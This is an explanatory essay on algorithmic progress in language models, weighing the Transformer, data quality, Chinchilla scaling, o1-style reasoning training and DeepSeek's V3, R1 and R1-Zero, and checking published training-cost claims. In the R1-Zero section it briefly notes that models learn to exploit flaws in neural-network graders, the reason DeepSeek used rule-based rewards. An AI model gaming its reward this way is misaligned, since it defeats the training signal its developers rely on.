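The largest Transformer run used about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the largest LSTM run used less than 10¹⁷, so the 20,000× figure depends on straight lines continuing for another five or six orders of magnitude. The lines fit the measured runs very well, but they could still bend at larger scales. Epoch AI points out that the dependence on scale might change as scale increases.

Small errors in the slopes also change the estimated gain a lot. The exponents of the LSTM and the Transformer differ by only 0.026. If that gap is wrong by 25% in either direction, and the lines still pass through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain for 2023 could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress in every case, so that conclusion is much more reliable than any particular multiplier.

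The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs. Better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* acknowledges that earlier comparisons disagree. A study of speech models found a steeper curve for Transformers, but a study of translation models found little difference.

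*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence at much larger scales. It compares Transformers with xLSTM, a modern descendant of the LSTM, using 672 models trained with between 2.8 × 10¹⁸ and 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. xLSTM needed less compute to reach any given loss. However, several of the researchers work at NXAI, which develops xLSTM, and their Transformers did not use mixture of experts. The result also can't test the extrapolation for old LSTMs, because xLSTM alternates two kinds of layer, a design taken from the Transformer. But it does make it less clear what would have happened without the Transformer. Researchers might have found another design that scales as well, and the 352× measures the Transformer's advantage only over the LSTM of 2012.

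### The case for data

All these experiments measure loss on a fixed kind of text, so they are poor at detecting the benefit of better text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of the gain came from data. Millidge's main example is Alibaba's Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge attributes the difference to the training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Developers also spend heavily on data. Millidge puts the yearly revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply it, at around $1 billion each.

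Millidge proposed settling the matter with an experiment like the one Patel and Han later ran. Their experiment produced the gains described earlier, 12-fold from data and 3.7-fold from model design. The two gains were mostly independent, so a developer could benefit from better text without changing the model. On average, model design improved efficiency by 1.24× a year, and data improved it by 1.51×.

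This doesn't contradict the MIT result. Patel and Han began with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so they left out the largest step. They also compared models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of by loss. A co-author of the MIT study, replying under Millidge's essay, agreed that the study provides little evidence about what drives capabilities in this broader sense.

The advantage of filtering data might shrink with scale, though. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on samples of Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web, with and without the usual quality filters. The smallest models did better on filtered text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text, and some even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order. They estimate that skipping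 the filters could become the best choice for a 240-trillion-token crawl at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is 10,000 times the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, so filtering should still help for now. But unlike the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, filtering helps small developers most.

Filtering is also only one way to improve data, and neither experiment tested synthetic data or data from paid experts, which may matter more for recent models. Epoch AI notes that capabilities improved in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms, which need growing compute to keep producing gains.

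In 2026 a small open project, nanochat, matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 1/600 of the $43,000 OpenAI spent in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives a plausible breakdown of the saving: 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software tuning and 8× from better data. All but the hardware figure are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they show how a large saving can arise without a breakthrough in any of its parts.

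### Many inventions, mostly cheap

Modern models use many inventions. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each one from the paper that introduced it. Nine took almost no compute because they only carry out the same mathematics more efficiently. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips.

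Researchers could have developed about half of the 36 advances with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2. They could also have developed about half with no more than eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that developers used widely when Llama 3 came out. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress much.

That conclusion depends on counting every innovation equally. A limit that blocked only Chinchilla would remove one item from the list but a large share of the efficiency gain. The count also covers only published, successful experiments, and often omits later tests of whether a method still helps in a large model. For scale-dependent methods, those tests are the expensive part. At 10²⁰ FLOP, a researcher could easily have dismissed the Chinchilla correction as noise. The Transformer was easier to recognise because it had a clear advantage even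 in small runs.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, is the most recent clear candidate for a large advance. Earlier models could already write out their steps. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the new element was large-scale reinforcement learning that trained the model to use those steps to notice its mistakes, split up hard problems and try another approach when one failed. Scores rose smoothly with more of this training and with more time to think about each question, which gave developers two new things to scale.

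On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74% on its first attempt. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 51%. But the gains were uneven, and on some writing tasks people did not prefer the preview version of o1 to GPT-4o.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) converts such scores into an efficiency gain:

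1. Fit a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's ordinary models.
2. Read off how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1.
3. Divide by the compute used for GPT-4o, the model that o1 was probably built on.

On GPQA Diamond, reasoning training improved performance about as much as a 9× increase in training compute would have, though it probably added less than 20% to the training compute. Estimates across several benchmarks and a similar pair of Claude models range from 1× to 100×, with a central value of about 10×.

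Judging by the Claude models, about half of this gain comes from the training and half from thinking longer. The two parts multiply, so each is worth roughly 3×. Thinking longer costs money every time someone uses the model, because it lengthens the output, by a factor of 10 to 20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The estimate of the gain rests on few models and on guesses about which model each reasoning model was built from. It comes mostly from mathematics and science, where reasoning helps most. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement.

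Epoch AI has called reasoning models "as big of an improvement as the Transformer", at least on some benchmarks. That comparison is consistent with the 6× to 26× gain measured for the Transformer in tiny training runs, but not with the gain of hundreds or thousands of times that the MIT team extrapolates for large runs.

Reasoning training may be scale-dependent too, because a model learns little from reinforcement learning if it almost never succeeds. In controlled experiments, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found the largest benefit in models that had seen some difficult problems in pretraining but had not mastered them. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that a lower pretraining loss strongly predicts better results after reinforcement learning. But nobody has measured how the efficiency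 gain from reasoning training changes with compute, which the MIT team did measure for the Transformer. Forethought considers scale-dependence likely but unproven.

The method left room for further gains. The industry analysts at SemiAnalysis say in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training alone.

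### Which tests each advance passes

The criterion of being first applies to models, and o1 meets it most clearly. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond questions, and o1 was the first model to beat them. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule meet the criterion only through later models that used them.

The Transformer accounts for much of the trend in compute savings. Without its 352×, the MIT team's total for 2012 to 2023 falls to less than 10×, or about 1.2× a year, before counting better data. The Transformer is far above that remaining trend, and the Chinchilla rule's 3.7× is also well above it. But the Chinchilla gain equals only about 14 months of progress at the usual 3× a year, and it would be very small at 10²⁰ FLOP.

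o1 came out four months after GPT-4o. At the trend rate of 10× a year, four months would bring a gain of about 2.2×. The central estimate of o1's total gain is 10×, well above that. The gain from training alone is 3×, only slightly above 2.2×, and the estimates are too uncertain to say that it stands out from the trend.

Other developers adopted all three methods, but they also adopted everything in Barnett's catalogue, including RMSNorm, a simplified way of rescaling numbers inside the model that improved efficiency by only 9% in the MIT tests. Adoption is therefore good evidence of a breakthrough only when the method also brings a large gain. Better data may have contributed more to benchmark scores since 2019 than any change in model design, but it came through many separate improvements, none of which has a strong claim to be a breakthrough.

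## Were DeepSeek V3 and R1 breakthroughs?

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, putting the cost of its final training run at about $5.6 million, and released R1 on 20 January 2025. The stock market reacted on 27 January, when Nvidia lost $589 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company in history. Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell by more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap*.

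*Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (Sheehan and Winter-Levy, 2025) explained that Nvidia's shares fell because investors feared good models would need far fewer chips than they had assumed. It added that cheaper AI could also raise total demand for chips. Amodei found the fall "baffling". The fall is poor evidence of technical merit because V3's cost had already been public for a month.

DeepSeek's V3, R1, and R1-Zero need to be judged separately. R1-Zero was an experimental forerunner of R1 that DeepSeek trained without worked examples of reasoning.

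### How V3 saves computation

V3 is a mixture of experts, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that most layers contain 257 small sub-networks, or experts. One of them processes every token. A router scores the other 256 for each token, and the model runs the eight with the highest scores and adds up their outputs. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all the parameters on every token would have taken about 18 times as much.

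Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and their chips idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek mainly relies on a small bias, which it adds to each expert's score when the router chooses experts. After every training step, it lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. In DeepSeek's test on a model with 229 billion parameters, this method raised the score on school mathematics problems from 70.7 to 74.5, but the MMLU score fell from 68.3 to 67.2. A penalty computed over a whole batch of text worked equally well in smaller tests, so the method looks like a useful refinement rather than a large gain.

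Multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces the memory V3 needs when it writes text. A Transformer normally stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token so that it doesn't have to recompute them. V3 has 128 attention heads in each layer, which compare tokens in parallel, and each head's keys and values are 128 numbers long. An ordinary design would therefore store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. MLA stores a compressed list of 512 numbers, plus 64 that carry word order, and computes the keys and values from those, which cuts storage by a factor of about 57. Epoch AI points out that MLA requires more arithmetic when the model writes long texts. MLA mainly makes V3 cheaper to run, so it explains little of the low training cost.

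Most developers at the time trained with 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy arithmetic in 8 bits, which in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits can represent at most 256 different values. Developers rescale a block of numbers to fit that range, and one very large number can then push all the others towards zero. DeepSeek rescaled in small groups, such as 128 numbers at a time, so that an outlier affects only the numbers in its group. It also moved running totals into 32-bit storage at short intervals and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trial runs of about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result. This method reduces the chip time each operation takes, which cuts the cost in dollars, but it doesn't count as an efficiency gain in FLOP because the number of operations stays the same.

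The remaining problem was moving data between chips. V3's experts are on different chips, and DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. Epoch AI calculated that moving data to and from the experts could have taken longer than the whole 55-day run if DeepSeek had done it naively. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to four machines and wrote a schedule that sends one chunk of data while the chips work on another. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the run used only about 23% of the chips' theoretical capacity, and finds it puzzling that V3 cost so much.

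Little of this was new in December 2024. Mixture of experts is much older, and DeepSeek had already used MLA and its fine-grained experts in V2, earlier that year. The newer parts were the balancing method and 8-bit training at this scale. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* mentions sceptics who thought supercomputing specialists had long been making such optimisations. It replies that the result matters more than the list of tricks, and that V3 is extremely good for the compute it used.

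### Amodei's arithmetic

Amodei accepted that V3 was efficient but argued that the saving was normal. The comparison was with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost "a few $10M's" to train. If costs fall r-fold a year, a lead of m months gives the usual saving of r^(m/12). If the new model is also worse by a factor of w on the scaling curve, then

expected saving = w × r^(m/12)

Amodei took r to be about 4 and said that Anthropic had trained Sonnet between 9 and 12 months earlier, which gives a saving of 2.8× to 4×. V3 was also worse than Sonnet, performing about as well as Sonnet would have with half the training compute, so w is 2 and the expected saving is 5.7× to 8×. Amodei used the top of that range and concluded that a cost about 8 times lower would be "totally normal".

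The 4× figure is a guess. Amodei's team had measured 1.68× a year in 2020 for algorithms alone. To reach 4×, he assumed that progress had sped up since then and included gains from hardware and engineering. One of the essay's examples suggests a faster rate, at least for prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4 and beat it on most benchmarks at about a tenth of the price, which works out to a 6.3× price drop per year.

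Amodei also counted the 9 to 12 months back from January 2025, but DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. Elsewhere in the essay, he puts the gap between the models at 7 to 10 months. With that gap, the expected saving at 4× a year is 4.5× to 6.3×, so an 8× saving would have been better than the trend.

The result depends heavily on the yearly rate:

| Yearly fall in cost | Expected saving, 9–12 months | Expected saving, 7–10 months |
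|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.6× to 6× | 3.8× to 5× |
| 4× (Amodei) | 5.7× to 8× | 4.5× to 6.3× |
| 10× | 11× to 20× | 7.7× to 14× |
| 16× | 16× to 32× | 10× to 20× |

If Sonnet's cost of "a few $10M's" means $20 million to $50 million, V3's actual saving was between 3.6× and 8.9×. At $30 million, it would be 5.4×.

At 3× a year, V3 is about on trend if Sonnet cost $30 million, and up to 2.3 times cheaper than the trend if Sonnet cost $50 million. At 16×, V3 is behind the trend at every price in that range, and DeepSeek should have spent only $1 million to $3 million if Sonnet cost $30 million. V3 is probably behind at 10× as well. These two faster rates are a severe standard for V3, though, because they describe training compute, not dollars, and MIRI's 16× comes partly from reasoning models released after V3.

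So V3 can look anywhere from somewhat ahead of the trend to well behind it, depending on the baseline. But it isn't far ahead at any of these rates, so on this comparison its efficiency was not a breakthrough.

Compared with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, however, V3 is far ahead of any plausible trend. Llama came out in July 2024, five months before V3, and took 30.8 million GPU hours to train. V3 took 2.8 million, about an eleventh, and its base model did better on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests. If training efficiency improved 10× a year, five months would bring a saving of only 2.6×, and even 50× a year would bring 5.1×.

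Both comparisons can be fair. Llama 3.1 was inefficient by the standards of closed developers, and it uses all 405 billion parameters on every token. V3 was therefore a large advance on what anyone could download and study, but probably not on what Anthropic or OpenAI could already do. Epoch AI, which had no model of its own, reached a similar view. Its best guess was that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American companies in software efficiency.

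### Objections to Amodei's comparison

Amodei had an interest in how V3 was judged. DeepSeek was a competitor, and his essay's main purpose was to defend American export controls on chips, which others were using V3 to attack. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to work more efficiently. An extraordinary saving would have supported that argument, so Amodei's case was stronger if the saving was ordinary.

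This matters because an essential number comes from Anthropic and nobody outside the company can check it, though that doesn't make the arithmetic wrong. Much of the suspicion in January 2025 was about DeepSeek's cost figure, but DeepSeek had published enough detail for others to do the calculation, and Epoch AI found the figure plausible for a model of V3's design. Amodei declined to give an exact cost for Sonnet.

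*Anthropic CEO* (2025), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, makes a more specific complaint. Anthropic released two models named Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the second in October 2024, and the article objects that Amodei used the age of the first but the coding ability of the second. In DeepSeek's own tests, the October version solved 50.8% of the SWE-bench Verified problems and V3 solved 42.0%.

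If the objection is right, a consistent comparison favours V3. If V3 was about equal to the original Sonnet, w is 1, and the expected saving at 4× a year over 7 to 10 months falls to between 2.2× and 3.2×. If w stays at 2 and the comparison is with the October version, which came out only two months before V3, the expected saving is 2.5×. In both cases, V3's saving of perhaps 5.4× would be around twice what the trend predicts. The October comparison is probably too favourable to V3, because Anthropic may have improved only the later stages of a model it had pretrained much earlier. Still, V3 could have been modestly ahead of the trend, a possibility Amodei ruled out when he called it "on-trend at best".

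*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* rejects the steady exponential trends of both Amodei and Epoch AI. If efficiency gains come in irregular steps, a model can't be on or off trend, and it is only useful to ask which steps it took.

### R1-Zero and learning without worked examples

Developers usually teach a model to reason by first showing it worked solutions, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek skipped this step and applied reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model, the version that had been through pretraining only. The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the procedure:

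1. Take 32 questions in mathematics, coding, science or logic whose answers a program can check.
2. Have the model write 16 answers to each.
3. Reward an answer for being correct, and for putting the reasoning and the final answer in the right places.
4. Adjust the parameters so that the better answers become more likely, then repeat with new questions.

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps. It did not reward the reasoning itself, and it did not use another neural network to grade the answers, because models learn to exploit the flaws of such graders.

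The method for the fourth step is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in earlier work. It scores each answer relative to the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can move in one update.

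The older standard method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well a partly written answer will turn out. That network is usually about as large as the model itself, and prediction is hard when the model may switch approaches halfway through a long answer. GRPO removes this second network, which saves memory and computation, but it doesn't clearly train models better. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, PPO did much worse with its default settings but came close to GRPO after careful tuning.

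R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the 74% that OpenAI had reported for o1. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of doing so. The text was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

This result depended on V3's strength. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they all get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about how to solve it. A model that answers a question correctly 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of getting it right at least once in 16 attempts, but at a success rate of 1% the chance is only 15%. V3's base model had also been pretrained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning therefore strengthened abilities that pretraining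 had already made possible, rather than teaching R1-Zero to reason from scratch.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, nevertheless called R1-Zero "significantly more important than R1" in *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025). It argued that reasoning models had seemed to depend on human experts to write or label examples, which is slow and expensive, and that R1-Zero removed this bottleneck wherever a program can check the answers. R1-Zero scored 14% on ARC Prize's puzzles, which were not among its training tasks, and R1 scored 15.8%. ARC Prize still thought that human examples were necessary for reasoning well across a wider range of subjects.

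Amodei's essay bases its verdict on cost, which can't show whether a method is new, so its failure to mention R1-Zero is a serious omission. But OpenAI has never published the full recipe for o1, so outsiders can't tell whether R1-Zero was a discovery or the first public account of something OpenAI already knew. As public science, R1-Zero has the best claim of the three to being a breakthrough, because DeepSeek showed that a simple method works at large scale and described it well enough for others to try. Some groups soon reproduced parts of it.

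### R1 and o1

DeepSeek made R1 by adding more conventional training stages. It fine-tuned V3's base model on thousands of readable solutions, many of them cleaned-up answers from R1-Zero, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for sticking to one language. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and fine-tuned again. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

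These stages improved R1's usefulness as a product more than its mathematical ability. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, less than two points above R1-Zero, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, below R1-Zero's 75.8%. On AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model answers ordinary requests, R1 scored 87.6 and R1-Zero scored 24.7. R1 was also much better at competitive programming.

R1 came out four months after OpenAI previewed o1. DeepSeek published scores for both models on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six. Epoch AI considered the models comparable for most uses but expected o1 to be slightly better overall, because companies tend to publish the scores that suit them. The gap was wider on ARC Prize's non-public puzzles, where o1 scored between 20.5% and 35%, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed, and R1 scored 15.8%.

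R1 was therefore not the first model to reach its level, and o1 was no longer OpenAI's best. In December 2024, a month before R1's release, OpenAI had previewed o3, which scored at least 75.7% on the same puzzles.

The cost test doesn't help much either. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, but there is no comparable public figure for o1. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens for R1, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, but Epoch AI attributes most of that difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

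Amodei's judgment that R1 "essentially replicates" o1 is fair on capability. He also thought that R1 was probably very cheap to produce once DeepSeek had V3, and Epoch AI agreed that most of the difficulty was in getting a good base model. But *Anthropic CEO* points out that Anthropic had no reasoning model of its own at the time, which gave it an interest in playing down the importance of such models. Working out a secret method within a few months was still an achievement. Sheehan noted that DeepSeek was the first company to replicate o1, and that Chinese companies had taken far longer to catch up with earlier American models.

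DeepSeek also releases its models' weights, which Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, observed that Amodei never mentioned. R1 displayed its whole chain of thought, while OpenAI showed users only o1's final answers. Amodei suspected that this display was a main reason for the public excitement and called it a choice of user interface. But R1's openness also helped researchers. ARC Prize, which had to speculate about how o1 worked, could now examine a similar system. This openness greatly increased what people outside a few companies knew about the frontier of capability, though it did not advance that frontier.

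### What other developers adopted

MLA is the easiest technique to trace. Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a public record of open-weight model designs, lists 36 models that use MLA or a close variant. Several are DeepSeek's own, but the list also includes Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, Mistral Large 3 from France and Sarvam 105B from India. GLM-5.4, which Raschka added in November 2026, almost two years after V3, also uses MLA.

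Moonshot openly used DeepSeek's architecture as the starting point for Kimi K2 and scaled it up to a trillion parameters, according to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*. Interconnects, whose author works at the research institute Ai2, reported in early 2025 that Ai2's model team was taking direct inspiration from the V3 report. Interconnects considered the report more valuable to most people than the weights, which are too large for them to run.

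Not every lab adopted DeepSeek's design. Meta's Llama 4 uses mixture of experts, but *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) lists it with a few large experts instead of many small ones. Llama 4 also keeps grouped-query attention, an older way of saving memory in which several attention heads share the same keys and values. Mixture of experts was already spreading before V3, so its later popularity is weak evidence of DeepSeek's influence.

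GRPO and 8-bit training are harder to trace because lists of architectures don't record how developers trained their models. The industry was already moving toward an approach to 8-bit training like DeepSeek's. Nvidia had announced that its next generation of chips would support rescaling in small groups, much as DeepSeek had done in software.

Judged by adoption, MLA has the strongest claim to being a breakthrough among V3's techniques. But DeepSeek introduced it with V2 in mid-2024, when few people outside the field were paying attention. Raschka notes that even V3's architecture became widely used only after R1 had made DeepSeek famous. The evidence of adoption also covers only open models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether they adopted MLA, rejected it or already had something better.

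## What do claims of lower cost include, and can they be checked?

DeepSeek's $5.6 million for V3 covers a single training run. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. The second figure is almost 900 times the first, but the ratio is useless as a measure of efficiency, because OpenAI's figure covers a year of experiments on all its models. Headlines about cheap AI confuse four different costs:

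- The cost of the final training run is the price of its chip time.
- The cost of all research and development compute adds the experiments, failed runs, data generation and unreleased models.
- The price per token is what a user pays for each piece of text the model reads or writes.
- The cost per solved task depends on that price and on how many tokens the model needs.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

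DeepSeek breaks the total down by stage in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. A GPU hour is one chip running for one hour.

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price, not what DeepSeek paid. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses prices from $1.50 to $3 an hour in its own cost estimates. At those prices, V3 would have cost between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

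DeepSeek says the total leaves out its earlier research and its ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a model to see how much it contributes. The table also has no entry for salaries or for collecting and preparing the training text. Nor does it have one for training an internal model from the R1 series, whose outputs DeepSeek used in post-training to teach V3 to reason.

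### Checking the figure from outside

Anyone can test whether the GPU hours fit the model that DeepSeek describes. Epoch AI did so in January 2025:

1. Take the training compute, 6 × active parameters × training tokens, which for V3 is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.
2. Divide by the chip time. The 2.664 million hours of pretraining are 9.6 billion seconds, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.
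3. Divide by the chip's theoretical maximum, which Epoch AI took to be 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic. The result is a utilisation of about 23%.

That is a normal figure, since Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for pretraining on the same kind of chip. If DeepSeek had secretly used five times as many hours on this run, its chips would have been working at less than 5% of capacity, which would be strange for a team that worked so hard to keep them busy. The check can also show that a claimed cost is too low. Even at 100% utilisation, the run would have taken about 600,000 GPU hours, so a cost of $500,000 would have been impossible at $2 an hour.

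Figures for other models are similar. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, reports that Apertus, a Swiss open model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens in about 6 million GPU hours. That works out to roughly 1.05 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU hour, compared with about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ for V3's pretraining. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas to predict that V3 would need 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 2.5 million GPU hours. It predicted a cost of only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper chip time.

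Outsiders have only DeepSeek's word that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and this is the weak point of the check. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as much text for twice as long and reported half of each figure, the calculated utilisation would still be 23%. Epoch AI considers 14.8 trillion tokens reasonable for a model of this size, and Apertus was trained on about as much. So the published figures are consistent with each other and with normal practice, which makes a large deception unlikely but doesn't rule it out.

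### R1's additional $294,000

DeepSeek gave no training cost for R1 when it released the model. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) suspected in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis, that the company withheld the figure because publishing it would reveal that DeepSeek had more chips than it had admitted.

In September 2025, DeepSeek published the cost of turning V3 into R1 in the supplementary material to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1*. The work took 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. R1-Zero accounted for 101,000 of those hours, creating data for fine-tuning for 5,000, and training R1 itself for 41,000. The figures for R1-Zero and R1 match DeepSeek's description of 512 chips running for about 198 hours and then about 80 hours. They are also in line with the $530,000 that MiniMax, another Chinese company, reported for the reinforcement learning of its M1 model,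 which used 512 chips of the same type for three weeks.

Before the disclosure, Epoch AI had estimated the cost at about $1 million. It didn't know how many answers R1-Zero generated at each training step, so it used the settings from an earlier DeepSeek project, which implied about 65,000. The real number was 512. That difference alone would have made the cost far lower than estimated, but each answer also used far more chip time than Epoch AI had assumed, so the two errors mostly cancelled out. An outside estimate can therefore be within a factor of four of the truth even when its main inputs are badly wrong, so closeness alone is not much evidence that the method works.

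The $294,000 comes on top of V3's $5.576 million, for a total of $5.87 million. The subheading of Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, a reprint of Nature's news story, gave $300,000 as the cost of making R1, and only the text below added the $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 also leaves out preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips and mentions in the paper without giving a cost.

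### What DeepSeek's chips cost

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues called the $6 million figure "wrong" and compared it to quoting the price of one component as the price of the whole product. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and H800. They estimated its spending on chips at well over $500 million, the total cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

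These are analysts' estimates, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them. They don't contradict the $5.6 million figure, which DeepSeek never presented as its total spending. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two companies use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training. V3's training run used 2,048 chips for about two months. If the estimate of 50,000 chips is right, that is about 4% of them, and less than 1% of the chip time they could provide in a year.

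The larger figures are more useful for judging who can compete. A newcomer with $6 million could not have made V3, because it would also have needed a large cluster, an experienced team and the results of DeepSeek's earlier experiments. But the cost of the final run is the better figure for judging how efficient the training method was.

### Research compute at three companies

How much the experiments add is usually secret. In January 2026, MiniMax and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, listed their shares in Hong Kong and disclosed what they had spent on research and development compute. Denain and Wu, who wrote their study for Epoch AI, compared this spending with the cost of the final runs behind the models that each company released. They allowed a delay of three months between spending and release. For most models, they started from an estimate of training compute and converted it to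 dollars:

cost = FLOP / (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU hour

They then compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

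The exact shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to 12.2%, but that is too low because the total still includes the research behind them. Z.ai's filing counts only computing services it bought from others and leaves out hardware it owned, so its true share may be below 12.3%.

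OpenAI's total is the least certain. According to Epoch AI, it comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last months of the year. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research costs spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research, bringing the total to $5 billion. The cost of the final runs is also uncertain. The largest was GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. The highest values, including a price of $3 per chip per hour, give about $1.2 billion. That is only about a quarter of the $5 billion, so the finding that final runs were a minority of the spending appears to hold.

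A comparison between companies therefore has to use the same kind of cost on both sides. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) does this by comparing the GPU hours used to train V3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Much of the elevenfold difference probably reflects better methods.

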